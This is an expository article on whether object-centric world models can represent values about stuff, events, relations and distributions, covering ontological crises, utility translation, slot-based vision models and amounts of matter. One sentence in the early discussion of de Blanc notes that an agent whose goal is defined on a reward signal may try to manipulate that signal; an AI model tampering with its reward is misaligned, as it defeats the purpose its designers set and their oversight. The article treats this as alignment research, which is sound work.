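# Values About Stuffs, Events, Relations and Distributions, and Whether a World Model Built from Objects Can Hold Them

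## What a value is attached to, and why it matters when an agent's model changes

A world model is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which the agent uses to predict and evaluate outcomes. Many world models in artificial intelligence (AI) consist of objects. Such a model might represent a room as a table, two chairs and a cat, each with a position, size and colour. People also care about things that do not look like objects, such as less suffering, trust between friends, a fair division of an inheritance, or a river that still flows. AI research and philosophy both bear on whether a model that contains only objects can represent such values, and what else it would need if it cannot.

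*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. Its makers then replace the model with a quantum one. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the new model may contain no reference to them, so it is no longer obvious how the agent should score any state of the world.

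The goal in this example was never about an object in the first place. No single atom has a temperature. For a simple gas of $N$ atoms, with masses $m_i$ and speeds $v_i$, the temperature $T$ follows from an average:

$$\tfrac{3}{2}k_B T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} m_i v_i^2$$

where $k_B$ is a constant of nature. Temperature is thus a macro-variable, a single quantity that summarises many small-scale ones. Physicists also have a more general definition, $1/T = \partial S/\partial E$, the rate at which a system's entropy $S$ grows with its energy $E$, and this one works for quantum systems as well as classical ones. So the aggregate outlives the change of physics, while the objects from which the agent computed it do not. An agent with nothing but the formula over atoms could not learn this from its goal.

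AI researchers use "ontology" to mean the kinds of entity that exist according to a world model. Philosophers use it to mean the study of what reality consists of, a distinction Pärnpuu (2016) draws in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes; de Blanc defines his on the set of possible states in the agent's ontology. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent changes its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one.

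*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects with properties such as shape and colour, and its utility function takes a list of these objects as input. When a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, the robot's software crashes because there is no longer such a list. Dai thinks that people are in much the same position. They model how much pain someone feels as a tag on a "person entity", and their preferences take that tag as input, not a table of particle positions. People avoid the crash by keeping the everyday model and using physics only where it helps with prediction. Dai calls this rather clever, but doubts that it would work in a future with many copies of one mind, or with minds that merge until they have no clear boundaries.

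How common ontological crises are depends on how broadly the term is defined. The wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example, and Pärnpuu opens with the same one. Dai had already rejected it, arguing that a world of selves, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world with gods added, since the number of gods may simply be zero. On his view, the believer stops believing in some things but still believes in the kinds of thing that most of her goals depend on. Pärnpuu's classification is wider because it covers changes of context as well as changes of granularity, such as the move from atoms to subatomic particles. In a change of context, the level of detail stays the same, but circumstances shift so far that a category needs to be reconsidered. *The Specification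 Trap* (2025) gives an example, arguing that the meaning of "fairness" shifts once AI systems take part in markets.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

One way to avoid this problem is to define the agent's goal purely in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

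His remedy is to translate the utility function. Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The old utility function is $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$. Suppose a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ takes each state of the new model to its counterpart in the old. Then $U \circ \phi$ is a utility function on the new model, which gives each new state the utility of its old counterpart. The map runs from new to old because the agent now needs utilities for the new states. The map is also stochastic, so a new state may correspond to several old states with different probabilities. Its utility is then the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities.

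To find $\phi$, de Blanc considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent's action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and the new state determines the probability of each observation. He looks for $\phi$ together with a map in the opposite direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent can translate its present state into the other model, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as its own model gives. De Blanc scores the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He searches for the maps that minimize the total mismatch over all actions and observations, in both directions.

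His test case is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which has four locations in the old model and five in the new. In the best of ten runs of a simple search, $\phi$ matched each end with the same end in the other model and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old inner ones. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which matches intuition.

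De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defines it only for finite-state models, and notes that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He also leaves open how to treat continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and an agent with new sensors. Another limit appears if the corridor agent's goal is instead to stand in the second location from the left. De Blanc's matrix then gives the second location of the longer corridor full value and the third, in the middle, a value of 0.503. Nobody chose that value for the middle location. It results from a criterion that compares the two models' predictions without using the utility function. When a new model makes distinctions that the old one lacked, this kind of translation determines how they affect value by matching predictions.

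More recently, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition for when a translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, learn different models of the same environment. Each model contains latent variables, which the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The two models make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and in each model $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if her latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition redundancy.

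If both parts carry the same piece of information, any variable that makes them independent has to contain it, so Bob's latent contains it. Conversely, Bob could have chosen $X_1$ itself as his latent, since conditioning on $X_1$ makes the two parts independent. Alice's guarantee then holds only if $X_1$ alone determines her latent. The same goes for $X_2$.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the small-scale conditions of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. The theorem also holds approximately, so de Blanc's agent is better off than it looked. A new physics that makes the same predictions about the chunks, and explains why the chunks match, must contain something from which the old temperature is at least approximately computable. But the theorem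 guarantees only that this function exists, and doesn't provide a way to find it inside an unfamiliar model. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that many distributions have no natural latent at all, and nothing ensures that the things people value are redundant in the way temperature is.

Even a perfect translation between an agent's old and new models doesn't settle what the agent should care about afterwards. *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Its default rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. The entry concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent. Its argument is aimed at people who are still undecided and would find it odd to end up with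 a utility function that is zero everywhere because no world has warmth as a basic ingredient.

The rule works for heat because the two levels correspond. It is harder to apply if people have valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, and then learn that they are physically different. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* raises the same difficulty with "person". Someone who has always valued whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Anyone who then redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities is also deciding, openly or not, how much chimpanzees matter.

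A commenter on that entry objects that the problem arises only when goals are written by hand. On this view, nobody sensible would write down a model of the world and point to the valuable items in it. An agent that learned from experience what the word "programmer" refers to could use the same learning mechanism again under a new physics. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will need to build $\phi$ by hand. It has less force against the question of what the agent's model can represent, which comes before translation, because a learning mechanism can attach the word "trust" only to something the model can represent.

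### Five kinds of value-bearer

A common way of writing down human values leaves open what those values are attached to. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) lets $X$ be the set of states of the world and represents human values as a function $f: X \to A$, where $A$ is a range of real numbers. The agent's own value function $g$ has the same domain $X$. Because $X$ is fixed and shared, an ontological crisis cannot arise. Max Tegmark (2014) gives an extreme version of this approach in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Quantum effects aside, he writes, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, though he doubts that physics has a well-defined end of time.

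A utility function on whole worlds can express any value if the description of a world is rich enough, so it does little to specify what that description must contain. Abram Demski (2020) points out in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that if worlds consist of quarks and the value concerns beauty, the utility function itself has to contain a detector of beauty. He prefers to assign values directly to events, meaning propositions that an agent can entertain, which need not describe complete worlds. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the essay, agrees that the problem of ontology is real but finds the answer incomplete, because Demski does not explain what language the agent uses to form its propositions or how it revises their values as it learns.

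Philosophers call the thing within a world that a value is attached to the bearer of value, meaning the kind of entity that is good or bad in itself. The easiest case is an object, such as one particular stamp that a collector treasures. Water is a stuff, which people measure instead of counting, so a thirsty traveller wants a larger amount of it. Things that happen form a single kind, which includes both events, such as a wedding that is over by midnight, and processes, such as a stream flowing past a window, which continue through time without being completed occurrences. Ann's trust in Ben is a relation, and it involves both of them. When four children share a cake equally, the equal shares are a distribution, the pattern of who has how much, which can change while the amount of cake stays the same.

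Some things people value fit more than one heading. A river is an object on a map, a mass of water and a process of flowing, and someone who wants to protect it may have any of these in mind. The headings still show what a model would have to contain for a given value to be expressed in it.

### A three-way test

An object list is the set of objects in a model together with each object's own attributes. A value can relate to that list in one of three ways. The test for which one applies is original to this reference. $L(w)$ denotes the object list of a world $w$, $a_i$ the attributes of the $i$-th object, and $V(w)$ how good the world is in the respect that matters.

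- **(a)** The value is a sum of separate amounts, one for each object: $V(w) = \sum_i v(a_i)$. The money in a drawer is like this, since each coin adds its own worth whatever the other coins are.
- **(b)** The value is a function of the whole list, $V(w) = F(L(w))$, but no such sum reproduces it. A left glove and a right glove make a useful pair, while two left gloves or two right gloves are useless.
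- **(c)** The object list does not fix the value at all: two worlds can have the same list and differ in value. A woman cares that the ring on her finger is the one her grandmother wore, and an exact copy would have the same shape, weight and scratches.

If the value of two gloves were the sum of their separate values, and two left gloves and two right gloves were each worth nothing, then $v(\text{left}) = v(\text{right}) = 0$, so a proper pair would be worthless too.

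Case (a) is attractive because it is easy to compute with. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats the usefulness of a population of AI programs as the sum of contributions from the programs now running, and calls this a simplification, since the true usefulness could depend on how the programs interact. The same paper uses a sum to represent a world in which a single bad program is a catastrophe, by letting a program's contribution fall without limit as its fitness approaches zero. But a sum cannot represent a value that depends on how the items go together, as with the gloves.

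The verdicts depend on two choices about the list, one of which is what counts as an attribute. If "once worn by her grandmother" counted as an attribute of the ring, the list would determine the ring's value after all, and a similar attribute could be added to account for any other value. The test therefore allows only attributes that an object has without reference to other things or other times.

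The other choice concerns which objects are on the list. If the list contains only atoms, the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees falls under (b), because closeness to 20 degrees depends on an average and can't be computed by adding up scores for single atoms. If "the air in the room" is on the list as one object with its own temperature, the goal falls under (a), as a sum with a single term. A defender of object lists can often add a larger object in this way, but someone, or some learning procedure, has to find that object, and find it again whenever the model changes. Even a relation such as Ann and Ben's friendship could be listed as a third object beside the two friends, though it is questionable whether the result is still a list of objects in any sense that matters.

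## How object-centric world models work, and what they assume about the world

Dai's robot was given its list of objects. An agent that sees through a camera receives pixels and has to construct the list itself. Object-centric models are neural networks trained to do this. They store each object in a slot, a vector (a row of numbers) that holds attributes such as position, colour and shape. Whether a slot matches anything people would call an object depends on how the network forms its slots and on how scenes produce images.

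### From pixels to slots

Many of these models use Slot Attention, a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A standard image-processing network first turns the picture into a set of feature vectors, each of which describes a small region and its location. The method then creates a number of slots and fills them with random numbers drawn from one shared distribution, so no slot starts out as the slot for cats or for the left half of the picture. Three rounds of the following steps come next:

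1. The network computes a similarity score $M_{ij}$ between every feature $i$ and every slot $j$.
2. It turns the scores into weights, $a_{ij} = e^{M_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{M_{il}}$. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so each feature has a total weight of one to divide among them. A larger share for one slot means smaller shares for the others, which Locatello and colleagues describe as competition between slots.
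3. For each slot, it takes the average of all the features, weighted by that slot's shares.
4. A small recurrent network, which has learned how to update slots, combines this average with the slot's old content.

Suppose one slot starts slightly closer to the features of a red cube than the other slots do. It gets a larger share of those features, so its content moves towards them and its share grows in the next round. The procedure is similar to k-means clustering, which groups data points around centres that move towards the points assigned to them.

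A decoder then turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that gives the slot's weight at each pixel. It blends the pictures using these weights. Training reduces the difference between the blended image and the original, without any labels showing where the objects are.

Locatello and colleagues measured how well the masks grouped pixels into the true objects on CLEVR6, a collection of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids. The score, which excluded the background, was 98.8%, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The method is less reliable at finding objects than this score suggests, since one run in five on another dataset cut the images into stripes. Locatello and colleagues write that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se". Nothing in the steps above distinguishes an object from a colour or a region, so the grouping depends on the training task.

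### Reading a value off the slots

Because the slots start at random, the cube may end up in the second slot on one run and the fifth on another. A value function on slots should therefore ignore their order. The simplest such function is a sum of separate scores, $\sum_k v(s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the content of slot $k$. This sum is case (a) of the three-way test, and it works for coins in a drawer but fails for a pair of gloves.

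A more general form is

$$V = \rho\Big(\sum_k \phi(s_k)\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ turns each slot into one or more numbers, the sum adds these up over all slots, and $\rho$ computes the value from the totals. For gloves, let $\phi$ be $(1,0)$ for a left glove and $(0,1)$ for a right one. The totals are the numbers of left and right gloves, and $\rho$ takes the smaller of the two, which is the number of pairs. For the average kinetic energy of a set of atoms, $\phi$ gives each atom's kinetic energy and the number 1, and $\rho$ divides the first total by the second.

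Manzil Zaheer and colleagues proved in *Deep Sets* (2017) that this form is fully general for objects of countably many kinds, meaning kinds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. As *Learning Set Functions with Implicit Differentiation* (2024) states the theorem, a function of a set of such objects ignores order if and only if it has this form, and the sum can be a single number. To see why, let $\phi$ of the $n$-th kind be $10^{-n}$. A set that contains kinds 1 and 3 then has the total 0.101, whose digits show exactly what is in the set, so $\rho$ can assign the set any value. Such a $\rho$ would be impractical to learn, because it has to read digits arbitrarily far to the right.

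The result is weaker for slots because they contain real numbers, which are not countable. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) points out that some order-independent functions of uncountable inputs do not have this form, but that continuous functions of at most $p$ objects do, with a sum that has $p$ components. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) reports that, for a fixed number of objects, the form can approximate any continuous order-independent function arbitrarily closely. In practice, then, it covers nearly everything under case (b).

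It covers nothing under case (c), because two worlds with the same slots have the same totals, and $\rho$ gives them the same value. No choice of $\phi$ and $\rho$ can make the grandmother's ring worth more than an exact copy. The rest of the analysis therefore depends on what the slots contain.

### When slots match the true objects

A network can reproduce every image perfectly even if its slots don't match the objects in the scene. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) explains why. If any invertible function scrambles the true attributes of a scene, a decoder that first unscrambles them will produce exactly the same images. In a scene with two balls, one slot could hold the sum of their heights and the other the difference. An agent that cared about the height of one ball would then find no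 slot for it.

Some researchers rule out such scrambling by making assumptions about $f$, that is, about how scenes produce images.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, assume compositionality, which means that each pixel depends on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when the attributes of object $k$ change slightly, then

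$$I_k(z) \cap I_j(z) = \varnothing \quad \text{for } k \neq j$$

They also assume irreducibility, which prevents two objects from counting as one. Take any way of splitting an object's pixels into two groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in $S$ with respect to the attributes. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can vary. Irreducibility requires

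$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}$$

The two halves of a car satisfy this because a change in the car's position alters both. Two cars that move independently do not.

If $f$ meets both conditions, an invertible model with a compositional decoder must put exactly one true object in each slot, though it may describe the object in different coordinates. The theorem makes no assumption about which objects tend to appear together, which is an advantage because a coffee cup makes a table more likely but is still a separate object. Brady and colleagues also trained existing models, including Slot Attention, on images of simple shapes. Models with lower reconstruction error and less overlap between slots generally recovered the objects better, although these models had more slot capacity than the theorem allows.

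Additivity, the assumption of Lachapelle and colleagues, is weaker than compositionality. The image is a sum of one picture per object:

$$f(z) = \sum_k f_k(z_k)$$

Several objects may affect the same pixel as long as their contributions are added together. The theorem also requires the individual pictures to be sufficiently nonlinear functions of the attributes, because a linear model stays additive even when its attributes are scrambled. Lachapelle and colleagues trained models on images of two balls that never appeared in the upper half together. With an additive decoder, the learned attributes matched the true heights with a score of 91.5, against 70.6 for an unrestricted decoder, although both reconstructed the images almost perfectly. On unseen images with both balls in the upper half, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7. An additive decoder cannot represent one ball hiding another. Slot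 Attention's decoder isn't additive, because its masks depend on all the slots, so the theorem applies to it only approximately.

A good decoder is also not enough to guarantee that a model generalizes to scenes with new combinations of objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) obtains this guarantee by adding a requirement that the encoder, which turns images into slots, stay consistent with the decoder.

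The most general condition is interaction asymmetry, from Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*. Its idea is that the parts of one thing interact in more complex ways than the parts of two different things. Nobody can move the front half of a car without the back half and still have a car, whereas a car can change its position and leave the street as it was. Formally, there is a number $n$ such that every derivative of $f$ of order $n+1$ that mixes attributes from two slots is zero, while no slot can be split into two parts for which the same holds. For $n=1$, the first half of the condition is

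$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } z_i, z_j \text{ in different slots}$$

which is additivity. The case $n=0$ is equivalent to compositionality plus irreducibility. The proofs go up to $n=2$, where $f$ may also contain products of two attributes from different slots, so that objects can genuinely affect each other's appearance.

Brady and colleagues tested the 2024 theory on CLEVR6, where shiny solids reflect one another. They trained a general-purpose network with one penalty on pixels that draw on several slots and another on unnecessary slot capacity. Together, the penalties raised a score for how far each pixel depends on a single slot from 54.8 to 83.8. The capacity penalty alone raised it to 80.3. Slot Attention with its usual decoder scored 95.3, but that decoder could not reproduce the reflections. Brady and colleagues intend the principle to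 apply to events and attributes too, but leave those tests to future work.

### Water, smoke, a shadow and a pile of sand

Brady and colleagues (2023) concede that translucency, reflections and the edges of overlapping objects break compositionality. Apart from this, the verdicts on the four cases below are inferences from the definitions and do not come from any of these papers.

When a table is seen through a glass of water, the pixels there depend on both the table and the water, so compositionality fails. Additivity fails too, because water bends light, and a change in the water's surface alters how the table contributes to the picture. Water in one jug satisfies irreducibility, since tilting the jug changes the whole surface. But once the water is poured into two glasses, the two levels can vary separately, and a single slot for all the water would be reducible. The theorems assume a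 fixed number of slots, so they do not cover a scene in which one body of water becomes two.

Let $b$ be the brightness of the background, $c$ the brightness of the smoke and $\alpha$ the smoke's opacity, between 0 and 1. A pixel's brightness is then $(1-\alpha)b + \alpha c$. This contains the product $\alpha b$, so compositionality and additivity both fail. Interaction asymmetry with $n=2$ allows such a product, but only if $\alpha$ and $b$ are linear in the attributes of the smoke and the background. Irreducibility fails if the wisps of a plume drift apart independently and share no attribute, such as colour.

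A ball's shadow on a coloured floor breaks compositionality, because the shadow's pixels depend on both the ball and the floor. If the shadow multiplies the floor's brightness by some factor, additivity still holds for the logarithm of the image, and Lachapelle and colleagues show that their results still apply after a known invertible transformation of this kind. The shadow gets no slot of its own, because its position follows from those of the ball and the lamp, so it has no attributes left to store. Under irreducibility, the ball and its shadow can even count as one object, since the pixels of both change whenever the ball moves.

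A pile of sand is opaque, so compositionality holds except at edges. If each grain has its own slot, invertibility fails, because most grains are hidden and the image doesn't reveal their positions. Lachapelle and colleagues note that two indistinguishable objects are enough to violate this assumption, and sand contains many. If one slot represents the whole pile by its position, width and height, the pile can meet every condition, as long as nobody divides it and the individual grains don't matter.

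Failures of compositionality mostly come from how light behaves. A glass marble is clearly an object, yet it violates compositionality for the same reason water does, while a lump of dough satisfies it. Water and sand differ from ordinary objects because they divide and merge, and because the right number of slots depends on whether one is looking at grains or piles.

### "Things" and "stuff" in computer vision

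Computer vision researchers have long separated "things", such as people, cars and cups, from "stuff", such as grass, sky, road and water. Things are countable and tend to have a characteristic shape. Stuff is amorphous, and people recognise it mainly by its colour and texture. In panoptic segmentation, which covers both, every pixel gets a category, and pixels that belong to a thing also get a number identifying which one, such as car 1 or car 2. Pixels of grass get no such number, so two lawns on either side of a road form a single region of grass.

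Slot models have no such division, because every slot has the same format. Locatello and colleagues list the treatment of the background as a limitation of their model, which typically spread a uniform background thinly over all slots. When they trained five models with more slots than necessary, only one learned to put the background in its own slot. This has little effect on the usual scores, which ignore the background. But it would matter to an agent that cares about the lawn, because each of its slots would hold a fragment of the lawn mixed in with a cube or a sphere.

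One remedy is to keep the list of objects but represent part of the scene outside it. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) describes SlotAdapt, an image generator in which slots hold the objects and a separate vector, called a register token, holds the background and the overall style of the picture. But the register token represents stuff only coarsely, since grass, sky and lighting all share one vector. Simulators that represent a liquid as particles, or as a field of density and velocity, don't use slots for it at all.

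### Evidence from new combinations

The main practical argument for slots is that they should help a model handle familiar properties in new combinations, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (February 2026). They generated scenes of three to six objects in three artificial worlds. In one, CLEVRTex, the combinations of shape, size and material give 192 possible objects. They reserved 20% of the possible objects for the test and trained on the rest (the easy setting) or on progressively smaller parts of it (medium and hard). Each training set had 40,000 images, with an average of 42 questions per image.

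The experiment compared two kinds of image representation. DINOv2, a widely used pretrained vision model, represents an image as 256 vectors, one for each patch. Its object-centric counterpart, DINOSAURv2, uses Slot Attention to compress these into seven slots. Another network, with either two or five layers, took the vectors as input and answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on unseen objects in CLEVRTex.

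| Training set | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| Hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The slots' advantage was clear with the small reader and mostly disappeared with the larger one. In the other two worlds it never exceeded two percentage points, and with the larger reader the slots often did slightly worse. Compression alone does not explain the gain, since compressing the 256 patch vectors into seven by other means lowered accuracy on CLEVRTex. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots help when data, variety or computing power is limited. When they gave a reader the true properties of every visible object, it was almost perfect on familiar objects, but its accuracy on new ones fell notably as the training variety shrank, so a correct object list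 does not by itself ensure good generalisation.

All of these scenes contained only separate solids, and the answers were "yes", "no", numbers of objects, and properties or named parts of objects. A model could do very well on such questions without representing how much water is in a jug. The study therefore supports slots as an efficient format for things, but it doesn't show how well they represent stuff.

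### Can any value be written into a slot?

A defender of object lists can answer every failure so far by allowing a slot to hold any attribute. For any value $V$, however much it depends on relations, history or distribution, the defender can write $V(w)$, the value of the whole world, into the slot of some teapot. The object list then fixes the value, and $\phi$ only has to read it from the teapot's slot.

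The reply is correct, but by the same argument a model containing only a teapot could hold every human value, so it gives no reason to prefer objects to anything else. The three-way test excludes such attributes by stipulation, which a defender may reject. A more informative question is whether a model would ever learn such attributes.

The identifiability theorems suggest that it would not, at least for the slots they describe, where each learned vector depends only on the attributes of one true object. A cube's slot cannot store "is the largest cube in the scene", because that can change when another cube grows. Nor can a slot store $V(w)$, which a change anywhere in the world can alter. So the conditions that guarantee each slot corresponds to one object also exclude the attributes that the reply depends on.

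In practice, one slot may hold information about several objects. Brady and colleagues found evidence of this in 2023 in models with spare capacity, whose decoders apparently ignore the extra information. Such a slot might well contain "largest cube", but the theorems no longer show where to find it. A designer could also let slots exchange information, for instance through a graph neural network, which passes messages between connected items. Locatello and colleagues suggest this for objects that interact.

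Some attributes can be learned even without labels. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, treat a slot as a sum of vectors, one for each attribute:

$$s \approx \sum_j f_j(c_j) + b$$

where $c_j$ is the object's colour, shape or size in vector form and $b$ is a constant. If this is right, the step from red to blue is the same vector for every object, and adding it to the slot of any red object should turn the object blue. Gandhi and colleagues report edits of this kind. They also prove that the attributes can be recovered, up to a shift and a change of order, under certain assumptions and with the slots already given. One assumption is that no attribute has as many possible values as two others multiplied together. Another is that each object draws its attributes independently of the other objects. That suits colour and shape, but it does not suit "has an equal share", which depends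 on what everyone else has.

With labels, a network can learn to predict any attribute for which its input contains evidence. Given only an image, it cannot learn to distinguish the grandmother's ring from its copy, because both produce the same image. A model that tracked the ring through years of video could store a record of where it had been, but someone would still have to ensure that the model kept that record.

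The identifiability theorems also bear on what happens when an agent replaces its model. Suppose that two models both meet the conditions for the same scenes and that $z_k$ contains the true attributes of object $k$. The old slot is some invertible function $h_k(z_k)$, and the new one is some other invertible function $g_k(z_k)$. The old slot is then $h_k(g_k^{-1}(s'_k))$, where $s'_k$ is the new one. A value that was a sum over the old slots becomes

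$$\sum_k v(s_k) = \sum_k v\big(h_k(g_k^{-1}(s'_k))\big)$$

which is again a sum over slots. No paper among those above draws this conclusion, but it follows directly from their definition of a correct slot. Under de Blanc's method, a goal need not keep its form in this way. Attributes that belong to one object survive the change. Those that the teapot trick adds have no such guarantee, since they are not functions of any one $z_k$.

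The argument requires both models to divide the world into the same objects. Lachapelle and colleagues take the division of attributes into blocks as given and leave open whether a model could learn it from data. If an agent has one slot for a heap of sand and its successor has a slot for every grain, no slot-by-slot translation exists between them. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents do not help if the agent values the mass of the sand. Mass fails their redundancy condition, because you cannot tell from half of a shapeless heap how much sand is in the whole.

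## Amounts of stuff: measuring instead of counting

When a child knocks down her sandcastle, there is one fewer thing in the world but no less sand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (2012) uses this example to introduce the difference between things and stuff. English marks this difference with count nouns such as "castle" and mass nouns such as "sand", "water" and "gold", so people say "three castles" but "three buckets of sand".

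Mass nouns have two marks. One is cumulative reference: water added to water is water, whereas two cats together are not a cat. If $P$ stands for "is water" and $x \sqcup y$ for two portions taken together, then

$$P(x) \text{ and } P(y) \;\Rightarrow\; P(x \sqcup y)$$

The other mark is divisiveness. Half of the water in a glass is still water, but half a cat is not a cat. Even water is divisive only down to a certain size, because the oxygen in it is not water. The linguist Lucas Champollion's definition therefore requires a word to apply to a thing's parts along a chosen dimension, such as volume, and only down to a chosen level of granularity. For water, that level might be one molecule. For fruitcake, it is unclear whether half a blueberry with some gluten stuck to it still counts.

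The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Mass Expressions* points out that cumulative reference does not separate stuff from groups of objects, because plurals have it too (apples added to apples are apples). A defender of object lists can therefore suggest that water is a group of very small objects.

### Why a value about stuff needs a measure

Suppose someone pours a litre of water from a jug into three glasses, which then hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 litres. There are now three separate bodies of water instead of one, but anyone who wants the water for drinking has gained nothing, because there is still one litre. An agent that represents this value needs a number that stays the same when stuff divides or merges.

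Krifka (2007), in *Masses and Countables*, a set of lecture slides on the meaning of such nouns, gives the condition for a measure $\mu$ to be additive. For any $x$ and $y$ that do not overlap,

$$\mu(x \sqcup y) = \mu(x) + \mu(y)$$

Kilograms and cubic metres are additive measures, but degrees Celsius are not, because combining two glasses of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40 degrees. Counting is also an additive measure, one that assigns 1 to each atom, which in logic means a thing with no smaller part of the same kind. Counting glasses of water is therefore a valid way to measure the glasses, but not the water.

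An object list can hold the amount of water if each body of water has an entry with its volume. Suppose an agent scores the list with a sum $\sum_i v(m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the volume of body $i$. For the score to stay the same when two bodies are poured together, $v$ must satisfy $v(m+n) = v(m) + v(n)$ for all volumes. If $v$ also never decreases, it must be proportional to volume, so $v(m) = km$ for some constant $k$.

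An agent with any other $v$ has a reason to pour water between containers for no useful purpose. Let $v(m) = \sqrt{m}$, so that extra water matters less and less. A litre scores 1 in a single jug, $3\sqrt{1/3} \approx 1.73$ in three equal glasses, and 10 in a hundred equal thimbles. Diminishing returns are reasonable, since a thirsty traveller needs the first litre more than the tenth, but the designer has to apply the curve to the total, as $F(\sum_i m_i)$. This falls under case (b) of the three-way test.

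Measuring stuff also requires choosing a measure. Krifka notes that "more wool" can mean more by weight, volume or length, and that half of a wire by length is not half by mass if one end is thicker. Grammar does not settle the choice. Krifka reports experiments by Barner and Snedeker (2005) in which people compared "stones" by number and "stone" by quantity, but compared the mass nouns "silverware" and "furniture" by number.

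### The diamond maximizer

The best-known value about stuff in AI alignment concerns diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of describing a program that, with practically unlimited computing power, would create as much diamond as physically possible. The goal is deliberately simple, so that any remaining difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values. The entry defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, so a stone that lasts two years is worth twice as much as the same stone lasting one.

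A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and contains about $10^{22}$ atoms. Cutting it in two doubles the number of stones but leaves some atoms on the new surfaces with fewer than four neighbours. For a roughly cubic stone, that is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ atoms, or one in twenty million. An agent that wanted as many diamonds as possible would therefore keep cutting, while Arbital's agent would rather not cut.

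An agent that weighed its diamonds would be indifferent to the cut, apart from lost dust. Weighing a diamond and counting its fully bonded atoms give nearly the same result here, but the difference grows as the pieces shrink. In a diamond cube two nanometres across, about a quarter of the atoms lie on the surface. If a stone were ground into such cubes, Arbital's agent would count about a quarter of its diamond as lost, while the weighing agent would count no loss. Both measures are reasonable readings of "amount of diamond".

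The definition also gives the defender of objects a strong argument, because it makes stuff countable at a lower level. A litre of water contains about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ molecules, and pouring it into glasses moves them without changing their number. On this view, people measure water only because they can't see the molecules, and a sufficiently detailed object list would contain everything that matters about amounts.

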